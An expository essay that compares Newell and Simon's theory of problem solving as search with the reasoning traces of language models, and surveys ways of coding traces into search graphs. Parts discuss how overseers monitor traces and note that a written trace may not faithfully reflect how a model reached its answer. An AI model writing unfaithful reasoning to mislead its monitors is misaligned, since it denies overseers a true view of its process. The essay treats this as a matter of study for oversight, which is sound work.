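# Search structure in model reasoning and the classical theory of human problem solving

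## The classical theory of problem solving as search

In cognitive psychology, problem solving means reaching a goal when one does not already know how. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the best-known account of how people do this, starting in the 1950s. They described problem solving as search, in which a person tries a step, judges where it has led, and then either carries on or goes back and tries something else. They inferred the search from think-aloud protocols, records of what people say while they solve a problem.

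Researchers now also apply the theory to reasoning models, language models that developers train to write out extended reasoning before they answer. This written reasoning, called the trace, often reads like the transcript of someone thinking aloud, who tries an approach, doubts it, and starts again, sometimes repeating the same attempt. Researchers describe these traces in terms from the study of people. Whether the terms fit is partly a scientific question, but it also matters to overseers, the people or programs that watch a model's reasoning and can intervene, because the shape of a trace might show that the reasoning has gone wrong.

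### Problem spaces and states

Newell and Simon distinguished the task environment from the problem space. The task environment is the problem as an all-knowing observer would describe it. The problem space is the solver's representation of the problem, made up of the states, operators and goal that the solver considers.

*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes two people who heard the same puzzle and built different problem spaces from it. Three men, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A nine-year-old, Cathy, pictured the men and the boat on the two banks and began moving them around. A sixty-year-old man answered at once that it would take two trips, since the men weighed 400 pounds in total and each trip could carry 200. When the experimenter asked how the boat got back, he replied that there must be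 a system of ropes or something. He moved to a space much like Cathy's only after the experimenter told him to assume that somebody had to row the boat back.

In *Human Problem Solving*, a 1971 article that shares its title with their book of the following year, Simon and Newell use "state" to mean what the solver knows about the problem at one moment. They count only what the solver can call to mind in a fraction of a second. The state is easily confused with the arrangement of the pieces, which in most puzzles is visible on the board. A chess player who notices that a move would lose the queen enters a different state even though the position is the same.

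An operator is a step that takes the solver from one state to another, such as sending two men over in the boat. The goal is what the solver wants to bring about, and there must be a way to test whether a state meets it. A solution is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to a state that meets the goal.

Trying operators at random would solve few problems. By Simon and Newell's estimate, people thinking aloud visit about ten states a minute, while the space for chess has perhaps 10^120. People have trouble even with tiny spaces. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a pyramid of discs from one spindle to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Four discs allow only 81 arrangements, yet adults have to work at the puzzle. Five discs allow 243, and most people find it very difficult. People therefore manage, or tolerate, very little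 trial and error. They get through larger spaces by using heuristics, which are rules for picking promising states or operators so that most of the space can be left unexplored.

Simon and Newell condensed the theory into four propositions:

1. A few gross characteristics of the human information-processing system, and only a few, stay the same from task to task and from person to person.
2. Those characteristics are enough to ensure that a person represents the task environment as a problem space and solves the problem inside it.
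3. The structure of the task environment determines which problem spaces are possible.
4. The structure of the problem space determines which programs, meaning step-by-step procedures, can solve the problem.

The characteristics in the first proposition are mostly limits. People work serially, one process at a time, and each elementary process takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Short-term memory holds only a few symbols; recall experiments suggested about seven. Long-term memory is practically boundless and quick to consult, but storing a new symbol in it takes five or ten seconds. A person therefore cannot keep a long list of earlier states to go back to. Simon and Newell added that a system that worked in parallel or stored symbols in milliseconds might search quite differently.

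### Which state, and which operator

After reaching a state, a solver can apply an operator to it or return to a state visited earlier. Search therefore consists of repeatedly choosing which state to continue from and which operator to apply to it. Heuristics can guide either choice. For example, a person proving a theorem who says "the expression is too complicated to work with" is judging a state, while one who says "It looks like Rule 7 would apply here" is judging an operator. Chess players use a method called progressive deepening to choose which state to continue from, returning to the same base position after each line of play.

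Hill climbing is the simplest heuristic that Simon and Newell discuss. The solver needs only a test of progress, and always takes a step that improves on the present state. The time this takes depends on the height and steepness of the hill, not the size of the surrounding country. But the climber may end up on the wrong hill. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) gives the example of someone in California who walks uphill until there is no more uphill, and who may end up on Nob Hill in San Francisco when the highest point in the state is Mount Whitney. The same problem arises on a small scale in the river puzzle, where the obvious measure of progress is the number of men on the far bank. Somebody has to bring the boat back, and each return trip lowers that number, so a strict hill climber would stop after the first crossing.

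Means-ends analysis gets around this by working on the differences between the present state and the goal. As VanLehn sets it out, the method runs as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and note the differences. If there are none, the problem is solved.
2. Look for operators that would reduce those differences, and choose one. If there are none, the attempt fails.
3. Check whether the chosen operator can be applied now. If it can, apply it. If some condition is missing, make that condition the new goal and return to step 2.
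4. Judge the resulting state. If it looks likely to lead to the goal, return to step 1. If not, the attempt fails.

The third step produces subgoals, intermediate aims that the solver adopts because reaching them should help reach the main goal. In *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) give the example of a journey from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference is more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight. To board one, the traveller must be at the airport with a ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become subgoals, which the traveller handles by the same method as the original problem. VanLehn points out that means-ends analysis does not specify what to do after a failure, so it needs a separate rule for backing up.

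Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw began building this method into a program, the General Problem Solver, in 1957. Its main novelty was that it separated the problem-solving procedure from the description of any particular task. To give it a new task, a programmer supplied the states, the operators and a table that matched each kind of difference with the operators that reduce it.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

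The theory's showpiece is a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and the sum has to come out right:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
  ------
  ROBERT        D = 5
```

With D given, nine digits remain for nine letters, which makes 9! = 362,880 possible assignments. Simon and Newell estimated that a solver who made and tested five assignments a minute would need a month, but many people finish in ten minutes or less. Those who succeed fill in the letters in nearly the same order: T first, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and finally O.

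The order comes from the arithmetic. A solver who always turns to the column with the fewest open possibilities will go roughly like this.

The rightmost column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 with 1 to carry. The next column is L + L + 1, which is odd for any L, so R is odd. In the leftmost column R is at least 5 + G, and since 5 is taken, R must be 7 or 9. The most useful column is O + E = O. Adding E leaves O unchanged, which can happen only if E is 0, or if E is 9 and a 1 is carried in from the right. T is already 0, so E = 9, which leaves R = 7.

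The column A + A must produce a 9, which requires a carried 1 and A = 4. The carried 1 comes from L + L + 1, which must equal 17, so L = 8. In the leftmost column, 5 + G plus a carried 1 makes 7, so G = 1. The digits 2, 3 and 6 are left for N, B and O. The column N + 7 must end in B and carry a 1, so N is three more than B. So N = 6, B = 3 and O = 2, and the sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

This strategy involves almost no search. Simon compares it with a cruder one, in which the solver tries digits letter by letter from the right and drops a line as soon as it yields a contradiction. That produces a tree of 68 branches, which is far more work but still far less than trying all 362,880 possible assignments. Simon concludes that once a solver has picked a strategy, "the course of the search depended only on the structure of the problem", and this is his most important point for reading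 anybody's transcript. He illustrates it with an ant on a beach. The ant's path is crooked and hard to describe, but the beach makes it crooked, and another small creature heading for the same nest might leave much the same track.

A protocol therefore often reveals more about the task than about the person. Simon allows that an observer can still learn which strategy the person followed, how fast the elementary steps go, and, from mistakes and recoveries, where memory fails. Simon and Newell took the common order of the letters as evidence that people are serial processors with small short-term memories. By itself, the order is rather weak evidence, because a computer with ample memory would fill in the letters in the same order if it used the same column rule. The case for human limits rests more on the other data they cite, such as eye movements, the protocols themselves and laboratory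 tests of memory.

### From a transcript to a program

Newell and Simon held psychology to an unusual standard. To explain how someone solved a problem, a psychologist had to produce a program that solved it in the same way. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) could check such a program only against qualitative features of human behaviour, because no finer data existed. As think-aloud protocols supplied finer data, researchers developed a method for analysing them. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012) describes the method's four steps. Stellan Ohlsson, a psychologist, went to Carnegie Mellon to learn the method and later used it in his own research.

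The analyst first finds the problem space by looking through the transcript for the concepts the person uses and the moves the person mentions. The analyst then reads each utterance as the result of some operator, which turns the transcript into a path through a sequence of states that can be drawn as a search graph. To infer the heuristics, the analyst collects all the states in which the person used each operator, looks for what those states have in common, and supposes that this feature prompted the choice. Finally, the analyst writes the heuristics as a program, runs it, and compares its steps with the person's.

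VanLehn's analysis of Cathy's two-minute protocol is a small example of the method. Each state is a record of who is on which bank, and the only operator is sailing. She follows two heuristics, which are to get as many men across as possible, and then as much weight as possible. She sends Medium and Small over and wants to send Large next, but objects that "someone has to sail the boat back". VanLehn codes this as a new goal, having the boat on the near bank, which is the goal means-ends analysis would produce at that point. Small brings the boat back, Large crosses, Medium brings it back again, and Medium and Small cross together.

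The fit is good, but the analyst supplied part of it. Shortly before the end, Cathy says that she can't think of anything. The experimenter tells her to keep talking, and she then sends Medium back with the boat. The simulation has an operator for that moment, although the transcript doesn't show how she arrived at the move. Ohlsson lists such gaps among the method's known difficulties, since people leave some steps unspoken and the analyst has to fill them in.

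### Why psychologists gave the method up

Ohlsson knew of nobody who had recently published a four-step analysis, and one reason he gives is the labour involved. Just transcribing a 20-minute protocol and dividing it into utterances could take ten times as long as the protocol itself. A full analysis took between 10 and 30 hours and produced a single data point, so sensible supervisors steered their doctoral students away from the method. Newell and Simon's account of one 20-minute attempt at DONALD + GERALD fills 95 pages of their book, and Ohlsson once needed 46 pages for a four-minute protocol.

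The deeper problem, which more labour would not have solved, was that people differ in kind. Ohlsson gave people a puzzle about the order of coloured blocks in a stack. Some tried to picture the whole stack and read off the answer, while others used the clues one at a time to rule out candidates. These are different problem spaces and cannot be averaged, so the method could only describe how each person solved a particular problem. Ohlsson tried to summarise a family of strategies in a kind of grammar, but concluded that even with the grammar he had no general statement to make about problem solving. Most researchers who still collect protocols now sort utterances into categories and compare the totals between groups. This yields averages but discards the order of the steps, which Newell and Simon regarded as the main thing a protocol has to offer.

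Means-ends analysis also failed as a universal strategy underlying individual differences. In many tasks people instead search forward from their current state, use hill climbing, or reason by analogy. In 1974 James Greeno studied a harder river-crossing puzzle, in which the people on the banks must never be outnumbered by their enemies, and found that solvers moved in short runs of correct forward steps rather than building up a stack of subgoals. The General Problem Solver was also less general than its name suggests, since someone had to write a new table of differences and operators for every kind of task. By 1971 Simon and Newell had already conceded that means-ends analysis was a special case of something broader, and that they could not say how people construct a problem space.

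Some of these objections are now weaker. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) addresses the labour involved by automating the coding of protocols. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) reports a system that searches for computational models of people's decisions. Given think-aloud text as well as people's choices, the system found models that predicted better than those it found using choices alone, and that differed from them in structure. So protocols carry information that behaviour lacks, and a machine can now extract some of it. Averaging over people who think in different ways is still as much of a problem as before.

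Ohlsson does not think any of this undermines heuristic search itself. When a problem is unfamiliar, some choices will be wrong, and a solver who has made a wrong choice can only try something else or give up. Any person, animal or machine that succeeds must therefore be able to act tentatively, judge the outcome and change course. By this argument, it is close to a necessary truth that solving unfamiliar problems requires heuristic search. The argument is limited to unfamiliar problems because an expert who recognises a problem can often recall the solution and hardly search at all.

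### Putting the theory to a reasoning model

If Ohlsson is right, attempts and retreats in a model's trace don't show that the model resembles a person, because anything that solves unfamiliar problems would produce them. A real correspondence would have to be in the details of the search: how many alternatives the solver considers from one state, how far ahead it looks, what makes it turn back, where it returns to, and whether its subgoals continue to serve the main goal. Simon and Newell attributed several of these details in people to a small short-term memory. A model can refer back to what it has written, so by their reasoning it might search differently.

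The General Problem Solver is a poor guide to how a language model works internally. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) notes how much the General Problem Solver's hand-built flow chart differs from today's machine learning. Programmers gave the program a problem space, but nobody writes one for a language model, so an analyst has to infer it from the model's trace, much as VanLehn inferred Cathy's problem space.

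Some researchers already report that models' reasoning resembles people's. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a scheme that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld developed from watching people do mathematics. The scheme divides their work into episodes such as reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and the study finds model traces "well-aligned" with it. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme sentence by sentence to a wide range of models. The resemblance is in the purposes the sentences serve, which does not establish that the model moves between states as a person would. Categories as broad as "plan" and "verify" would also fit most competent written mathematics.

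There is also evidence on the other side. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had language models continue the think-aloud remarks of students working on chemistry problems. The models' versions scored only 0.16 for similarity in meaning to what the students said, or 0.19 when the models had more context. The models also stayed much closer to what came before than the students did. Where one student said only "Two atoms", a model wrote an orderly solution in several steps. The models were imitating students, so the result concerns how they write more than how they solve problems, but it is still a reason not to take fluent, humanlike text as a record of humanlike search.

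Training can also directly teach a model to write traces in the form of search. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) trained a model on searches from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers generated these searches with a modified form of A-star, a well-known search algorithm. Their version picks the next branch by adding the number of arithmetic steps already taken to a score based on strategies that human players use. They flattened each branching search into one line of text, with the word BACK wherever the algorithm returned to an earlier state. They say they do not assume that the model runs the algorithm internally. A trace that looks like search may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

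In practice, models are far easier to study than Cathy, because their transcripts are already typed and another model can code them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a language model to count the places where a trace backtracks or sets a subgoal. This is code-and-count again, and it discards the order of the steps. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) kept the order by recording how far into the trace each intermediate solution appeared. It extracted every such solution from the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, on four kinds of puzzle, and checked each one with a simulator. On the simpler puzzles, the model often reached the correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones.

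An overseer would want to catch such behavior as it happens, along with loops, stalls and drift away from the goal. The simulator could mark those later attempts as wrong because it could check any solution to the puzzle. An overseer usually has no such checker and must judge from the shape of the trace. This is hard because the problem determines much of that shape, as DONALD + GERALD shows. A model that backtracks ten times may be stuck, or it may be working on a problem that would make any solver backtrack that often.

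## How a written trace is turned into a search graph

Researchers must decide what counts as backtracking before they can count how often a model does it. They must make similar decisions about states, operators and subgoals. These decisions vary so much that two researchers can report different amounts of search in the same trace.

### States, operators, returns and subgoals

Newell and his colleagues drew transcripts as problem behaviour graphs. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) explains how to draw one for a puzzle like DONALD + GERALD and describes an early program that tried to do it automatically. Each node is a state, written as a list of what the person knows at that point, such as that D is 5. Each link is an operator that adds a little to the list, such as working through one column of the sum.

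The program had to infer much of what people left unsaid. It assumed that every piece of knowledge had a source, so if a person said that R was 7 without explaining why, it looked for a chain of operators that could have produced the 7. It also inferred returns to earlier states. When a new conclusion contradicted an old one, the program dropped the steps behind the old conclusion and continued from the state before them, even if the person had not mentioned a change of mind.

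Returns are hard to define because a state is what the solver knows, and a solver who comes back from a dead end knows that the dead end is there. Taken literally, the theory implies that a solver who remembers the dead end never returns to exactly the same state. *Protocol Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a person looking for a nine-letter word in a grid of letters. The person guesses that the word ends in -ER, extends this to -INNER, gets stuck, goes back to -ER and tries -DINER. The chapter describes the step back to -ER as a return to an earlier state, but gives the state after the return a new number.

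Most researchers who study models avoid this problem by using the position in place of the state. A return then means continuing from an earlier position, and the graph omits whatever the solver learned in between. This loses the distinction between returning with new knowledge and returning without it, but positions have the advantage that a program can check them.

The Game of 24 suits this approach. The player must make 24 from four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. The state is the set of numbers still available. An operator replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient, so every complete attempt takes exactly three operators. A subgoal is a set of numbers the player would like to reach, such as 3 and 8, because 24 is one step away from it. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* codes a subgoal as a link that runs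 backwards, from 24 to the state the player wants.

When an outside program runs the search, the graph is a log of what the program did, so nobody has to reconstruct it. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026), for example, a program runs the search on the Game of 24. It keeps the tree of partial solutions and uses a language model only to propose next operations and judge how promising each state is. A reasoning model that writes one long trace keeps no such log, so a coder has to recover the graph from the prose.

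### A worked example

Suppose the numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 9, and a solver produces this trace:

> 4 times 6 is 24, but that leaves the 2 and the 9. 9 times 2 is 18, plus 6 is 24, with a 4 left over. 4 times 6 again, no, still the 2 and the 9. 9 times 4 is 36, over 2 is 18, plus 6 is 24.

The graph looks like this, with the operators numbered in the order the solver applied them:

```
{2, 4, 6, 9}
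  |
  |-- 1: 4x6 --> {24, 2, 9}                                  abandoned
  |
  |-- 2: 9x2 --> {18, 4, 6} -- 3: 18+6 --> {24, 4}           abandoned
  |
  |-- 4: 4x6 --> {24, 2, 9}                                  abandoned
  |
  |-- 5: 9x4 --> {36, 2, 6} -- 6: 36/2 --> {18, 6}
                                  -- 7: 18+6 --> {24}        solved
```

The solver applied seven operators and passed through seven distinct states, counting the start. The solver returned three times, always to the start. The breadth at the start is three, because the solver tried three different first moves (4×6, 9×2 and 9×4), and the greatest depth is three. Apart from the start, only the state {24, 2, 9} came up twice. Waterman and Newell gave each visit to a state its own node to keep the order of events, so their drawing of this trace would have had eleven nodes, four of them for the start.

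Because the states follow rules, a coder can also compare the search with the whole search space. The solver was right to give up on {24, 2, 9} and {18, 4, 6}, since neither can make 24. It also missed an easier route: 9 − 6 = 3, 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 2 = 24.

The rules can allow more than one reading of a trace. If the solver had said only "4 times 6, no" the second time, the fourth operator could have started from {18, 4, 6}, which also contains a 4 and a 6. It would then have led to {24, 18}, a new state, and the repetition would have disappeared. The coder can rule out this reading only because the solver also mentioned the 2 and the 9.

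### Strict and loose coding

In strict coding, every state can be checked against the rules of the task, as in this example. In loose coding, which has no such check, the coder counts phrases that suggest a change of mind or labels each sentence with the activity it seems to perform. Loose coding is far more common because strict coding works only for tasks with explicit rules, which excludes most of what people ask models to do.

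The simplest loose method is to search the trace for phrases from a list. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measures backtracking with a fixed list that includes "hold on", "scratch that" and "on second thought". "Wait" alone makes up 87% of the matches for phrases that signal a reversal. The researchers call this a surface measure. They had not yet checked it against hand labels, and they use it only to compare conditions.

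Nothing on the list appears in the trace above, even though the trace contains three returns. A solver who went straight to the answer and added "Wait, let me check that I used every number" would score one, despite never returning to an earlier step. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates the use of "wait" to reconsider from its use to check by tracking the probability the model assigns to its answer as the trace goes on. That probability often jumps at some point. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a reconsideration or an extension of the current idea, and after it, mostly a double-check.

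How often a model writes "wait" also depends on how it was trained. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word through the training histories of openly released models. In 18 cases, developers took a model that hardly ever used "wait" and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18. Of 14 models that started without the word and were then trained on written reasoning traces, 13 began using it. In one experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to open sentences with "Wait" and then applied reinforcement learning. Its use of the word fell from 7.5 times per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to none, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

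These results cover only the word "wait" and don't show how much the models backtracked without it. Kou and colleagues gave one model, OLMo-3, partial solutions to continue, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" soon followed 47.1% of the faulty solutions and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The word therefore carries information about errors, but how much depends on the model and its stage of training, so an overseer could not apply one model's threshold to another.

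Labelling activities captures more than counting words does, but the categories differ from study to study. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts an admitted error, a restart or a change of strategy as backtracking, and labels the exploration of valid alternatives separately. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) groups backtracking with expressions of confusion and proposals for new plans. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) lists backtracking as one of 28 elements of reasoning and defines it as revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning paths. None of these definitions requires the solver to continue from an identifiable earlier state. The three returns in the worked example could reasonably count as backtracking under one scheme and as ordinary exploration under another.

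Loose coding can cover a range of problems that no strict scheme could. Li and colleagues applied their 28 labels to 192,000 traces from 18 models and to 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from people, including on dilemmas and other problems with no single right answer. Nearly every element appeared in the models' traces, but models and people differed in when the elements appeared and in how closely they monitored their progress. It's hard to say how much of the overlap comes from the breadth of the labels.

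Coders can agree with each other and still share a wrong convention. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace that suggests four approaches in a row might contain four backtracks, one, or none. Even so, on 20 examples, the human coders' counts ranked the traces in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.91). In other cases, the convention itself is unclear. The annotators for *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a scheme that labels both the steps of a trace and the links between them, could not agree on whether a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula was reasoning or planning. This led them to disagree about the links too, because a link's label depends on the labels of the steps it joins.

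A language model used for labelling can get the direction of a trend wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences written by OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. The share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% to 15.9% according to the experts, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one model judge. That judge still agreed fairly well with the experts on individual sentences (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A second judge correctly reported a rise.

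A trace can be turned into a graph without strict coding. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts traces at cues such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", then has a language model group the pieces into nodes with labels such as validation, joined by links that can be marked as backtracking. The result looks much like a search graph, but its nodes are activities and there is no rule to check them against. On 130 test traces, five language models gave nodes the correct label 75% of the time on average, and their graphs scored about 70 out of 100 for similarity to reference graphs that another language model had drawn and people had then checked.

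### 4,947 attempts at the Game of 24

The best example of strict coding for human search is the experiment in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, which its researchers believed was the largest think-aloud study to date. They recruited 700 people online to play the Game of 24, and asked 640 of them to say everything they were thinking as they played. The other 60 got no such instruction. Each person had three minutes for each of ten problems, which ranged from easy to hard and were drawn from a pool of 200. Software prompted anyone who went quiet.

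Of 6,400 trials, the researchers discarded 1,240 because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the game, and another 213 mostly because the same person had too many empty trials. That left 4,947 trials from 541 people. The discarded trials may not be typical, because someone who sees the answer at once has little to say, and someone who is struggling may stop talking to concentrate.

The researchers turned the recordings into graphs as follows:

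1. A speech-recognition model transcribed each recording, and a language model filtered out the irrelevant transcripts.
2. Another language model read the transcript, together with the starting numbers, the player's submitted answer and the time taken. Guided by ten examples that the researchers had coded by hand, it wrote a short computer program that built the graph out of operations and subgoals.
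3. A checker ran the program and looked for steps that used a number the player no longer had, or that gave the wrong result.
4. If the checker found errors, the language model tried again, up to five times, and the researchers kept the version with the fewest.

A check like this catches illegal steps but not legal steps that the player never mentioned, so a coder that invents plausible arithmetic would pass. A checker that requires correct arithmetic would also count a player's slip as the coder's mistake. If a player says that 9 times 4 is 32, the player is, in Newell and Simon's sense, in a state that contains a 32, so the coder is right to record it.

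To test reliability, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand and measured how much the graphs differed, using graph edit distance. This is the number of nodes and links one would have to add, remove or change to turn one graph into the other, divided by the number in the larger graph. In the worked example, the full graph has seven nodes and six links, with each state drawn once. A coder who missed the step to {24, 4} would leave out one node and one link, so the distance would be 2/13, or about 0.15.

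All seven language models that the researchers tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two humans agreed with each other. The gap was modest for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reliability the researchers describe as moderate. They add that even the graphs that differed most from the human versions usually captured the path from the starting numbers to the answer, but this is only mildly reassuring because the model was given the submitted answer. The abandoned branches, which hold most of the information about search, are harder to code.

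The human coders took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code the 50 trials. At that pace, the full set would have taken 816 hours. Claude coded the full set in under two hours for $74. Even the hand coding, at about ten minutes for each two-minute trial, was far quicker than the old four-step analysis. Much of that difference must come from fixing the problem space in advance, because nobody had to work out how each player represented the game. That was the laborious part of the old method, and arguably the most interesting.

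The researchers used a silent control group to test whether talking changes the search. People who thought aloud solved 49% of their problems, against 53% for the control group on the same problems, which was just short of a statistically significant difference (p = 0.067). They were also significantly slower, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7. Thinking aloud barely changed which problems were easy and which were hard. The problems' success rates correlated at 0.79 between the two groups, close to the 0.83 between two random halves of the think-aloud group. Speaking seems to make people a little slower and perhaps a little less accurate. It is harder to know whether it alters the steps they take, since the control group left no transcripts.

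The researchers then asked whether different people search in the same places. For each problem, they collected every run of one to five consecutive operations. They measured how strongly people's choices clustered with a Gini index, which is 0 if every run is different and 1 if all are identical. They also simulated a solver that picks legal operations at random, using the same number of operations as the people had. People clustered far more than the random solver, especially on runs of two and three operations, so they share whole sequences of steps as well as preferences for particular steps.

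But people would cluster more than a random solver even without any human limits. Any solver that aims at 24 will favour moves that lead towards it, and will therefore cluster, as solvers of DONALD + GERALD do. A better comparison would be with a competent program that lacks those limits, such as one that checks which pairs of numbers can still make 24. Any clustering people showed beyond that program's would be due to something specific to people.

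Avoiding division is more likely to be a human habit. People tried division much less than the other three operations. They solved only 20% of attempts at the 29 problems that require it, compared with 59% for the rest, and in 47% of the failures on those 29 they never tried to divide. Most divisions leave a fraction, which partly explains why people avoided them, but not why someone would spend three minutes on a problem without dividing once.

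### ReJump

*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace as a tree and a sequence of jumps between the tree's nodes. Each node is a partial solution, linked to the one it was built from, and the jumps are listed in the order they occur in the trace. Storing both keeps the order of the visits, which a graph with one node for each state would lose, and the shape of the search, which a list of visits would hide. Each jump is labeled as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack. A calculation derives a step, a verification goes back to check an earlier step, and a backtrack goes back to an earlier node to try something else from there.

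In the worked example, the tree has seven nodes and three of them are leaves, where a line of reasoning ends: {24, 2, 9}, {24, 4} and {24}. The jump layer has ten entries, of which seven are calculations and three are backtracks. Zeng and colleagues define six measures on this structure, and the example gives the following values:

| Measure | What it counts | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Leaves in the tree, including incomplete attempts | 3 |
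| Jump distance | Average number of tree links between one attempt's leaf and the next | 3.3 |
| Success rate | Share of attempts that are correct | 1 in 4 |
| Verification rate | Share of jumps that are checks | 0 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of attempts made after the first correct one | 0 |
| Forgetting | Whether the trace calculates its way to the same leaf twice | Yes |

There are four attempts but only three leaves because the solver reached {24, 2, 9} twice. A coder who read the second "4 times 6" as a deliberate check would label it a verification, and the sign of forgetting would be lost. The correct label depends on the solver's purpose, which the arithmetic doesn't show. ReJump therefore defines states strictly, at least in the Game of 24, and the moves between them more loosely. On general mathematics problems, it defines states more loosely too, because no fixed rules determine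 what a partial solution may contain.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracts both layers. On 82 Game of 24 traces with known graphs, its output scored about 0.94 out of 1 for similarity on each layer. However, Zeng and colleagues had started with the graphs and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write matching traces, which people then reviewed. A model's own prose may well be easier for it to decode than the sprawling output of a reasoning model. The researchers say real Game of 24 traces involve too much exploration to check by hand, so the method is least tested on the traces with the most search. They instead checked real traces from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with shorter searches, where human reviewers accepted about 80% of the graphs on the first extraction. With three extractions per trace, at least 90% of traces had an acceptable graph, but that helps only if someone picks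 out the acceptable one.

The task seems to shape much of a model's search, as the beach shapes the path of Simon's ant. Zeng and colleagues compared five reasoning models from early 2025, and all five tried far fewer solutions on MATH-500, where a problem usually has one or two sensible routes, than on the Game of 24. But the search also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta were about equally accurate, yet DeepSeek-R1 explored more solutions and made longer jumps between them, while Grok succeeded with a larger share of the solutions it tried.

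Extracting a search graph requires the complete trace. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, ran a tournament of 27 models but could extract search trees from only 14, because companies with proprietary models release summaries that leave out intermediate steps. An overseer inside such a company would have the complete traces, which outsiders generally lack.

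### Three grades of correspondence

The claim that models search as people do can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. **Descriptive correspondence.** The trace can be described as search, with states, operators and returns.
2. **Behavioural correspondence.** The model's search shares regularities with human search beyond those that the task forces on any competent solver.
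3. **Process correspondence.** The heuristics that people use would regenerate the model's trace, and the search written in the trace decides the answer.

Descriptive correspondence requires that independent coders produce much the same graph from a trace, and that a trace can fail to fit the description. The second requirement is easy to neglect. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* acknowledges that its coding scheme assumes people play the Game of 24 by searching, and its graphs cannot represent a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here." Reporting how much of each trace falls outside the graph would show how well the description fits. If Ohlsson's argument about unfamiliar problems holds, even a perfect fit would tell us little about how models compare with people.

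Testing for behavioural correspondence requires people and models to work on the same problems, coded in the same way, and a baseline that is good at the task but has no human limits. Progressive deepening in chess is an example of the kind of regularity to look for. According to Simon and Newell, every player in Adriaan de Groot's studies used it, constantly returning to the base position, although the game does not require this. A program could instead keep a list of promising positions and always continue from the best one, and a chess program that did so seemed to search a good deal more efficiently. Simon and Newell concluded that the players' habit comes from the limits of short-term memory. If a model that could reread its whole trace showed the same habit, the task would not explain it.

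Memory limits might not explain this shared regularity either, because the model could have copied it from the plentiful human reasoning in its training data. The history of "wait" shows that phrases can spread this way, and the structure of a search can too. Zeng and colleagues found that after a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, its trees for the Game of 24 were more similar to DeepSeek-R1's (0.43 out of 1, up from 0.36), and so was its pattern of jumps (0.91, up from 0.87). A shared regularity is therefore better evidence of a shared cause when it responds to the same changes in conditions, for example if it weakens in both people and models when memory becomes less of a constraint.

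Process correspondence has two parts, and each needs its own test. The first is Newell and Simon's standard, which requires a program that solves the problem in the same way. The program should also predict the steps in traces it has not been fitted to. Matching the final answers is not enough, and Simon and Newell compare it to predicting that a rabbit will come out of the hat without knowing how the trick works. Answers alone do little to identify the process. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, adding think-aloud text changed the type of best-fitting model for 69.4% of the 72 participants.

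The other test is to alter the written search and see whether the answer changes. If a researcher deletes the branch that led to the answer and the model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that branch. Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test on models playing a board game, fitting programs to the models' choices and then deleting parts of the traces. Only the first test is practical with people, because researchers can't delete a sentence from a person's train of thought and run the rest again. The evidence on whether the written search affects the answer could therefore be better for models than it has ever been for people.

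An overseer needs only descriptive correspondence and reliable coding to notice that a model has returned to {24, 2, 9} for the fifth time. To conclude from the trace why the model chose its answer, the overseer also needs to know that the written search determined that answer. Neither task requires the model to search like a person, although human likeness would make it safer to apply warning signs drawn from studies of people.

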